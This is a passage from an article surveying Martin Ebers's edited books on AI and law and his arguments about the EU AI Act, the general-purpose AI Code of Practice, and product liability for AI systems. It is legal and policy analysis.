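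That works for a program that follows fixed instructions, but much less well for a system that has learned its own strategy, because the programmer may have had no view about the kind of deal it would make. A court could still hold the user to the contract by reasoning that anyone who uses such a system accepts the risk. This is simple and protects the other party, but someone can then owe money under a contract that no human intended.

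Ebers's introduction, "Artificial Intelligence, Contracting and Contract Law", is the second chapter, as his survey was in *Algorithms and Law*. In both books he placed a technical chapter before the legal ones, which is sensible because legal arguments about AI often rest on a mistake about whether a program merely executes instructions or learns.

### *Privacy, Data Protection and Data-driven Technologies* (2024)

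Ebers edited this volume with Karin Sein, a professor of civil law at Tartu. They ask whether EU data protection law is still fit for purpose, and how it can protect privacy without stifling innovation. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, wrote the preface.

Routledge's *Privacy, Data Protection and Data-driven Technologies* has thirteen chapters in five parts: an introduction; consent; AI and communication between machines; blockchain, robots and legal tech; and advertising, biometrics and emotion recognition. Estonia gets more attention than usual, with Sein's chapter on the state's consent service, which lets people allow companies to use data the state holds about them, and another chapter on biobanks.

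Several contributors think the GDPR falls short. Federico Galli and Galileo Sartor write of a "mismatch" between it and behavioural advertising, which selects advertisements based on what a person has done online. Monika Zalnieriute goes further, calling the GDPR inadequate for facial recognition in public spaces. In her title she criticises "procedural fetishism", the belief that surveillance becomes acceptable once an organisation has followed the right steps. Her concern is that the GDPR permits too much, whereas companies usually complain that it is too strict. Tupay, Ebers and colleagues had taken up that complaint in 2021, when they asked whether data protection was toxic for innovation.

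Ebers and Sein wrote the introduction, on the challenges that data-driven technologies pose for privacy law. Ebers also contributed a chapter on personal care robots, a subject close to his research in Munich on robots for older people.

Data protection law is particularly hard to apply to care robots. A robot that helps someone out of bed or reminds them to take medicine has to observe them closely, often through cameras and microphones. Much of what it records is health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly than most other data. It also records visitors and nurses. The person it looks after may have dementia and be unable to give valid consent, or may depend on the robot so much that they cannot realistically refuse. Leaving out the camera would protect privacy but could make the robot unsafe.

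### *The Cambridge Handbook of Generative AI and the Law* (2025)

Ebers's largest English project is a handbook on generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images. He and the American lawyer Ryan Calo joined Zou and Poncibò, who had edited the contract volume, to work on it. The handbook appeared online on 8 August 2025. Zou and her co-author Ellen Lefley describe its central question as how to "harness the transformative benefits of AI while mitigating its risks".

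*The Cambridge Handbook of Generative AI and the Law*, edited by Zou, Poncibò and colleagues, has 26 chapters in four parts. The first explains the technology and its effects on society, the second compares regulation in different countries, and the third covers fields of law such as copyright, competition and criminal law. The fourth deals with lawyers, courts and public administration. There, Zou and Lefley ask whether the right to a fair trial under the European Convention on Human Rights includes a right to a human judge.

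Ebers's chapter, "LawGPT: LLMs under Legal Services Regulation", is also in the fourth part. LLMs are large language models, the systems behind chatbots. He had already written about LLMs as providers of legal services in a 2024 German handbook on ChatGPT.

The problem is easiest to see in Germany, where only qualified people may provide legal services outside court. Meyer and Luz Barreiros (2025), in *The German Legal Services Act and the Smartlaw Case*, examine the leading decision on software. The Smartlaw program asks users questions and assembles a contract from prewritten clauses. The Hamburg bar association argued that this was unlicensed legal advice. In 2021 the Federal Court of Justice disagreed, because the program doesn't examine the user's individual case and resembles a book of forms.

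A language model is harder to classify. Someone can describe a dispute with their landlord in their own words and get an answer about that dispute, which looks much more like an examination of an individual case. But the company behind a general chatbot may never have offered legal advice, and may even tell users not to rely on it. Treating every such answer as a legal service would close off a cheap source of help for people who can't afford a lawyer, while exempting them all would let a company avoid the licensing rules by replacing its advisers with a chatbot.

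Ebers supports the case for caution with figures on hallucinations, which are answers that a model makes up. Andrew Bell, Chief Justice of New South Wales, quoted the figures when he launched the handbook in Sydney in October 2025, and thought they should "ring alarm bells". Bell (2025), in *Remarks on the launch*, reports that Ebers cites a 2024 Stanford study of more than 200,000 queries to GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. The models hallucinated in 69 to 88% of their answers to specific legal questions.

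The figures were alarming for 2024, but they are a poor guide to current products, because all three models date from 2022 or 2023 and much stronger ones had replaced them by the time the handbook appeared. If the main reason to restrict legal advice is to protect people from errors, the case for restricting software weakens as the software makes fewer errors. Even an accurate system would still raise problems of confidentiality and of who compensates a client for bad advice. Ebers advises legal tech companies, so it counts in his favour that he reported figures so unwelcome to the industry.

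Bell (2025) also reviewed the handbook in *Book Review*, calling it "an outstanding resource" and praising its international range. He found it "more discursive than it is dogmatic", which he thought right for a book meant to inform and prompt reflection. His one reservation was that some of the rules it describes had already changed. At the launch, he doubted there would be a second edition, because the field moves so fast.

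The praise deserves somewhat less weight because Bell had launched the book, much of the review repeats his speech, and it appeared in the law journal of Zou's own university. His reservation is sound, though, and he could have pressed it harder. He quotes with approval a chapter whose authors say that Canada is developing a comprehensive AI law like the EU's, but the Canadian bill had lapsed in January 2025, seven months before the handbook came out.

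### The other volumes

Ebers's remaining volumes are mostly in German, and several are for practising lawyers.

| Volume | Year | Co-editors | Publisher | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Künstliche Intelligenz und Robotik* | 2020 | Christian Heinze, Tina Krügel, Björn Steinrötter | C.H. Beck | Handbook on the law of AI and robotics |
| *Algorithmic Governance and Governance of Algorithms* | 2021 | Marta Cantero Gamito | Springer | Governing by algorithm, and rules for algorithms |
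| *Legal Tech* | 2023 | None | Nomos | Commentary on legal technology, arranged by keyword |
| *Rechtshandbuch ChatGPT* | 2024 | Benedikt Quarch | Nomos | Language models in legal and business practice |
| *Neue europäische Produkthaftung* | 2025 | Beate Gsell, Ann-Kristin Mayrhofer, Clemens Danda | Nomos | The EU's new product liability rules |

All four editors of the C.H. Beck handbook were founders of RAILS, so Ebers seems to have found co-editors through the association from the start. The ChatGPT handbook, which he edited with Quarch, covers the fields where companies and public bodies use language models, including employment, medicine, insurance, tax administration and the work of notaries, as well as the German rules on legal services. Quarch is a co-founder of RightNow, a legal tech company that buys consumers' claims, so both editors have ties to the industry. Ebers's chapter in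 the product liability volume covers private damages claims under the new rules.

Sources disagree about some of the dates. RAILS and Singapore Management University date the Legal Tech commentary to 2023, while Örebro University lists a "5th ed." of 2025. Five printed editions in two years would be very unusual, so the number probably refers to updates to an online commentary, which German legal publishers often count as editions. The bookseller Wildy dates the paperback of *Algorithms and Law* to February 2023, but a German library catalogue gives 2021 for the same ISBN. The paperback has the same 297 pages as the hardback, so it is a reprint rather than a new edition.

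Örebro University's list includes entries from 2026 but no edited volume from that year. Ebers and Sein's privacy volume came out in paperback in May 2026. According to Schweitzer, a German bookseller, Ebers is co-editing a commentary on the AI Act with Zou.

The totals in his biographies are less reliable. The number of books rises from ten in 2020 to 16 in the Routledge volume and 24 at Singapore Management University, while the last two biographies both give "over 120" articles. The totals may include journal issues, which Örebro University lists among his edited collections.

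### *Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance*

Since 2024 Ebers has also edited an open-access journal, *Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance*. His co-editors-in-chief are Rumman Chowdhury, of Humane Intelligence and Harvard, and Megan Ma, of Stanford. The 20 board members listed on Cambridge University Press' *Editorial board* page include philosophers and computer scientists as well as lawyers. Several had worked with Ebers before, including Zou, and Tom Melham and Ugo Pagallo, who both wrote chapters for the generative AI handbook.

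Ebers and Poncibò edited the first issue of 2025, *Comparative Perspectives on the Regulation of Large Language Models*, and co-wrote its five-page introduction. Comparison is useful here because a company usually offers much the same model in many countries, and their rules differ widely. For example, the EU has a general statute on AI, while Japan and the United Kingdom rely more on guidance and on rules for particular sectors. A journal can also cover a single development within months, while a handbook takes longer.

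## What does he argue about the EU's rules on AI and on liability?

Ebers argues that the AI Act, the EU's general regulation on AI, doesn't match duties to risk in the way it is meant to. He has also argued that a draft code for makers of general-purpose AI models went beyond the Act. He also argues that new product liability rules could help injured people rely on breaches of the Act in court.

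### The law in December 2026

The AI Act bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of manipulation. It sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, for example those that select job applicants or form part of a medical device. Some other systems, such as chatbots, are subject only to transparency requirements, and most are subject to no requirements at all. Makers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and be built into many products, have separate duties.

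The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said in an interview with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI*, that about three weeks after that date the Commission asked companies about their safety practices.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*) that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

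The new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules still apply to older products. Manufacturers are liable even without fault, which the directive describes as the only way to share the risks of modern technology fairly (Council of the European Union, 2024). A German bill to implement the directive, published by the Bundestag, would replace the country's 1989 statute and expressly cover makers of AI systems.

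The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims under national law easier to prove, but later withdrew it. According to Jahangir, incidents involving AI agents have since led several members of the European Parliament to call for new liability rules.

### Is the AI Act truly risk-based?

Ebers (2024) concludes in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the EU chose to balance risk reduction against the costs of regulation rather than try to eliminate all risk. He bases this on the AI Act's recitals, under which rules should be tailored to the intensity and scope of the risks, and on the EU treaties, which forbid legislation that goes further than its aims require.

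Ebers argues that a legislator who wants this balance must weigh benefits as well as harms, rely on evidence, and regulate uses instead of technologies. The rules must also impose proportionate burdens and allow wrong classifications to be corrected. Ebers finds that the Act falls short in eight ways, but thinks the Commission can fix much of this without a new law.

| Subject | Alleged defect | Proposed remedy |
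|---|---|---|
| Fundamental rights | Risk analysis permits trade-offs across society, but conduct either violates a right or does not. The EU also has no general power to harmonise human rights law. | None within the Act |
| Benefits | The Act looks at what AI may harm and not at what it may improve. | Weigh benefits as a separate criterion when revising the high-risk list |
| Evidence | Legislators settled the risk categories by political compromise. | Require evidence, a clear method and published reasons |
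| Closed list | The Act classifies typical uses in advance, whatever the risk of the particular system. | Issue guidelines, and amend the list and its exemptions |
| General-purpose models | "Systemic risk" is vague, and computing power is a poor measure of it. | Revise the threshold, add benchmarks and develop a common method |
| Definition of AI | It covers nearly all software, including predictable programs. | Issue guidelines that adjust the duties to the technology |
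| Overlapping laws | Companies face similar but different duties under data protection, medical device and machinery law. | Issue guidelines on how the laws fit together, and amend sector laws where these are not enough |
| Overlapping authorities | Several regulators may pursue the same conduct and even fine it twice. | Name a lead authority and explain how the others should cooperate |

Ebers uses a medical example to show why an AI system's benefits matter. Some opaque neural networks are more accurate than systems whose reasoning a doctor can follow. The EU's Medical Device Regulation allows a manufacturer to show that a device's benefits outweigh the risk from its opacity. The AI Act also applies to the device, but it is unclear whether the Act permits this trade-off.

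The closed list can include tools that pose little risk and omit others that pose more. A tool that finds duplicate records can count as high-risk because of the sector where it is used, and its provider must then document why it should be exempt. A robot that talks to elderly people every day can affect their mental health, but the high-risk duties may not apply because it isn't a medical device.

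The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. Ebers objects that smaller models can be just as risky. He also attributes the threshold to lobbying by France and Germany, which wanted to keep the start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha below it.

His criticisms of the list and of the overlapping laws are persuasive because he supports them with specific provisions. But his first two objections conflict. If nobody may trade off a fundamental right against other interests, the Commission can't excuse a discriminatory recruitment system because it saves employers money. Yet he wants the Commission to weigh benefits against risks when it decides which systems are high-risk, and many of those systems are on the list because they threaten rights. He accepts that risk-based rules usually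 need other rules alongside them, but doesn't explain what limits this weighing should have.

Daniel Leufer and Fanny Hidvegi reject his starting point. In *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, they argue that the Act protects human rights poorly because it moved away from the GDPR's rights-based approach, and that a more consistently risk-based Act would not solve the problem. Their argument is strong, and Ebers's own first objection supports it. His position is easier to defend for physical safety, where regulators have long weighed risks against benefits.

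The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, supported the research. Ebers discloses this and describes the work as independent. CCIA's *AI Act Lacks Genuine Risk-Based Approach, Reveals New Study With Concrete Fixes* (2024) presented the study as a warning about overregulation and compliance costs. The article itself is less one-sided, since Ebers also criticises the Act for leaving out autonomous weapons and some care robots. But most of his remedies would reduce the burden on companies, so the funding is worth bearing in mind.

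### Should other countries copy the Act?

In 2025 Ebers published the article *Rethinking AI Governance: Why the EU's AI Act Should Not Set the Global Standard*. He had already made this case at the end of the 2024 article, where he argued against the idea of a "Brussels effect", in which EU rules spread because other countries or global companies adopt them.

He thinks other countries are unlikely to copy the AI Act. The GDPR dealt mainly with one problem, but AI raises many loosely connected ones, and governments disagree about which of them to regulate. The Act also depends on other EU laws on product safety, discrimination and data protection, so it would make little sense on its own.

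He also thinks other countries should not copy the AI Act. AI affects countries differently, and if the Act has bad effects, copies would spread them. When national laws differ, legislators can learn from each other's experiments. The EU had to base the Act on its power to regulate the internal market, which is why the Act addresses fundamental rights through product safety law. Most other countries are free to protect those rights directly.

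So far the prediction has held up fairly well. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, reports that Singapore prefers flexible governance, Australia and New Zealand rely on existing laws, and Switzerland has chosen targeted changes. Norway is adopting the Act, but as a member of the European Economic Area it adopts much of EU market law anyway. South Korea is a better counterexample, since its general AI statute has special duties for "high-impact" systems.

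*Brussels effect or experimentalism* also doubts that the Act will have a Brussels effect, but objects to treating the matter as a contest between regulators, because the EU and other countries may cooperate in developing rules. This weakens Ebers's case a little, because a country can borrow one part of the Act, test it and report the results without adopting the whole Act.

### Did the Code of Practice go beyond the Act?

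The AI Act describes the duties of general-purpose model makers only in broad terms. Makers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Those whose models pose systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk. The Code of Practice sets out how a company can meet these duties.

In Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025), published on 8 April, Ebers attacked the third draft of the code. His argument runs as follows:

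1. The Commission can approve the code through an implementing act, which is a measure for carrying out existing legislation.
2. The Court of Justice has held that an implementing act may neither amend nor supplement that legislation.
3. The draft contained duties that are not in the AI Act.
4. The Commission would therefore exceed its powers if it approved the draft unchanged.

He gave three examples for the third step. Makers of models with systemic risk would have had to obtain external risk assessments before releasing them. Developers would have had to make reasonable efforts to find out whether protected content came from a crawler that respected robots.txt, a file in which website owners state what automated programs may collect. They would also have had to reduce the risk that systems built on their models repeatedly produce infringing content, and to prohibit such uses in their terms.

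He also objected to how the code was drawn up. An EU regulation governs the drafting of harmonised standards, the technical standards that European bodies write at the Commission's request. No comparable rules governed the code, which nearly 1,000 stakeholders discussed, with ten experts coordinating. The European Parliament had no input, and the member states had no oversight. Ebers thought the code needed proper safeguards because the Court would probably regard it as "part of EU law", as it does harmonised standards.

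The final code came out in July 2025. It dropped one of the three requirements Ebers had singled out for criticism, the duty to check how others had collected protected content. It kept the copyright safeguards for a model's output and the ban on infringing uses. It also kept external evaluation, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe enough and for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator.

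The best answer to Ebers is in the Act's wording. *The AI Act’s GPAI Code*, an analysis of the second draft, finds that ambiguities in the Act give the AI Office substantial discretion. For example, Ebers is right that the Act does not require external evaluation, but recital 114 mentions "independent external testing" as one way to evaluate a model. A code that asks for such testing in some cases could therefore count as an interpretation of the Act. His objection to the crawler check was stronger, because the Act contains nothing comparable about data that someone else collected.

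He also overstates the similarity between approved codes and harmonised standards. He writes that a company following an approved code would enjoy a presumption of conformity, but Article 53 of the Act uses that phrase only for the standards. The Article lets companies rely on a code to demonstrate compliance, a weaker effect. The Commission and the member states' AI Board declared the final code adequate in August 2025 without the implementing act on which his constitutional argument depended.

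Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General Purpose AI Code* explains that signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies by other means. Meta refused to sign and complained, much like Ebers, that the code went beyond the Act.

This argument is somewhat inconsistent with his 2024 article, where he listed codes among the tools with which the EU could "amend, supplement, modify or even delete" many provisions, mostly to make the Act less burdensome. In 2025 he insisted that a code can only clarify. The later view is legally sounder, because delegated acts are the means of amending parts of the Act. But he had also asked in 2024 that the code stick to the letter of the Act, so he did not simply change his mind.

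### Who is responsible for a modified model?

In *Upstream, Downstream, and in Between* (2026), Ebers and Vargas Penagos discuss how EU law divides duties along the "value chain" for general-purpose models, from the companies that train them to those that adapt them or build them into products.

The AI Act does not settle when a company that adapts someone else's model takes over the maker's duties, as the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. The Commission's guidance of July 2025, described in CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, fills this gap. Under the guidance, the company usually becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25. Few companies will come close to the threshold. Ebers's earlier objection to computing thresholds applies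 here too, since a small amount of extra training can remove a model's safeguards.

A different test applies to finished high-risk systems. Ebers (2025), in *Die neue Produkthaftungs-Richtlinie*, explains that a company takes over the provider's duties if it makes a change that was not foreseen in the original safety assessment and that affects compliance. The Product Liability Directive largely follows this test. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market, is liable as a manufacturer unless they prove that their change did not cause the defect.

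The two tests can give different results. A company that slightly adapts a general model for diagnosis could become liable as the manufacturer of the diagnostic system without becoming the provider of a new model. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* proposes a more flexible division of responsibility, based on who controls a risk, can foresee it, benefits from it and can deal with it. That would fit individual cases better than a computing threshold, but companies would find it harder to predict.

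### Can a breach of the AI Act support a damages claim?

In his 2025 chapter, part of the Örebro project on private rule-making, Ebers asks whether the new directive makes possible AI claims similar to follow-on claims in competition law. In a follow-on claim, victims of a cartel rely on a decision that an authority has already made. If the Commission has found an infringement, a national court must accept that finding in a case about the same facts and the same company, so the victim can concentrate on loss and causation.

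Ebers argues that, strictly speaking, neither the AI Act nor the Product Liability Directive binds a civil court to an authority's findings. But he sees a close connection between the two laws. The AI Act sets safety requirements for high-risk systems, and the directive treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety that EU or national law requires. Breaching a requirement can therefore establish a defect if that requirement protects the interest that was harmed. The directive also helps the injured person prove their claim.

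Suppose that a company sells an AI system that looks for tumours in scans, and that the AI Act's high-risk duties already apply. The system is less accurate than the Act requires. It misses a patient's tumour, and treatment starts months late. A claim would go through these steps:

1. The patient identifies a mandatory product safety requirement. The accuracy rule qualifies because it concerns the system itself. A hospital's failure to use the system properly would not, since that is a rule about use.
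2. The patient shows that the rule aims to prevent this type of harm. Accuracy in a diagnostic system protects health, so this should be easy.
3. The patient proves the breach. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if it refuses, the court presumes a defect for that reason alone.
4. Once the patient has proved the breach, the court presumes that the system was defective. The company may rebut this.
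5. The patient proves damage, for example that the cancer spread. A missed tumour that caused no injury would not be enough.
6. The patient deals with causation. Ebert (2025), in *EU Product Liability Directive*, quotes the rule that a court presumes causation if the damage is typical of the defect. The company could reply that earlier treatment would have made no difference.

An authority's intervention can help with the third step. The directive's recitals state that a recall does not by itself create a presumption of a defect. Ebers thinks a recall can still be prima facie evidence of one, which a company can undermine by showing, for instance, that it acted on a mere suspicion. He takes a similar view of harmonised standards. Companies follow them voluntarily, so a breach probably does not trigger the directive's presumption, but it can still suggest a defect. Compliance does not guarantee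 that a product is free of defects, because people may be entitled to expect more safety than the law prescribes.

He acknowledges that the directive compensates individuals for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and damage to private property or data, but not for purely financial loss, discrimination or violations of privacy. He lists incidents that would give no claim, such as a chatbot's false accusation that a professor was a terrorist, wrong answers from a tax chatbot, and automated trades that cost investors 20 million dollars.

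Beate Gsell and Ann-Kristin Mayrhofer, who edited the volume with him, respond in *Konkurrierende nationale Haftungsregeln und Dienstleistungshaftung*. They agree that these limits are serious and therefore don't expect a large number of cases at the Court of Justice. They also agree that diagnostic software can be defective because it produces wrong information, though they note that Georg Borges, another specialist in IT law, disagrees. Their main criticism is of the directive, under which a person harmed by a program's bad advice may have a claim, while someone harmed by the same advice from a human does not. They find no convincing reason for this difference. It is also a problem for Ebers's argument, which depends on where courts draw the line between the two.

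Because of the postponement, the patient in the example can't rely on the AI Act's accuracy rule until August 2028. A system sold before then will generally stay outside the high-risk duties afterwards, unless its maker significantly changes the design. The patient could still use the safety requirements of the Medical Device Regulation, which already apply, and the directive's other presumptions. A court might also take the Act's future requirements as a guide to what patients may expect, but the company could answer that legislators deliberately gave it more time.

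The earlier date, December 2027, matters less for his argument because it applies to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. These mostly cause discrimination or financial loss, which the directive does not compensate. The follow-on claims he describes will therefore mainly concern AI in physical products, and for the next year and a half they will have to rely largely on older safety laws.

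### Does he use his earlier theory of remedies?

His two criticisms of AI regulation draw little on his habilitation book on rights and remedies. The article on risk does not cite the book. In a footnote, he calls the individual rights in the AI Act "rudimentary" because people can only complain to an authority or ask for an explanation of certain decisions. He does not ask what else they should be able to claim, which was the book's central question. His criticism of the Code of Practice concerns the Commission's powers, not private claims.

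The liability chapter is closer to the book and cites it twice, on when a Commission decision binds a national court and on how liability deters harm. It also returns to the relationship between public and private enforcement. But its test of whether a safety rule protects the injured person comes from the directive, so the test is weak evidence that Ebers was applying his own criteria.

He expressly leaves aside whether a breach of the AI Act can support a claim under general German tort law. His generous 2016 criteria for when a rule protects individuals would matter most here, because such claims could provide compensation for some of the discrimination and financial loss that the directive does not cover.
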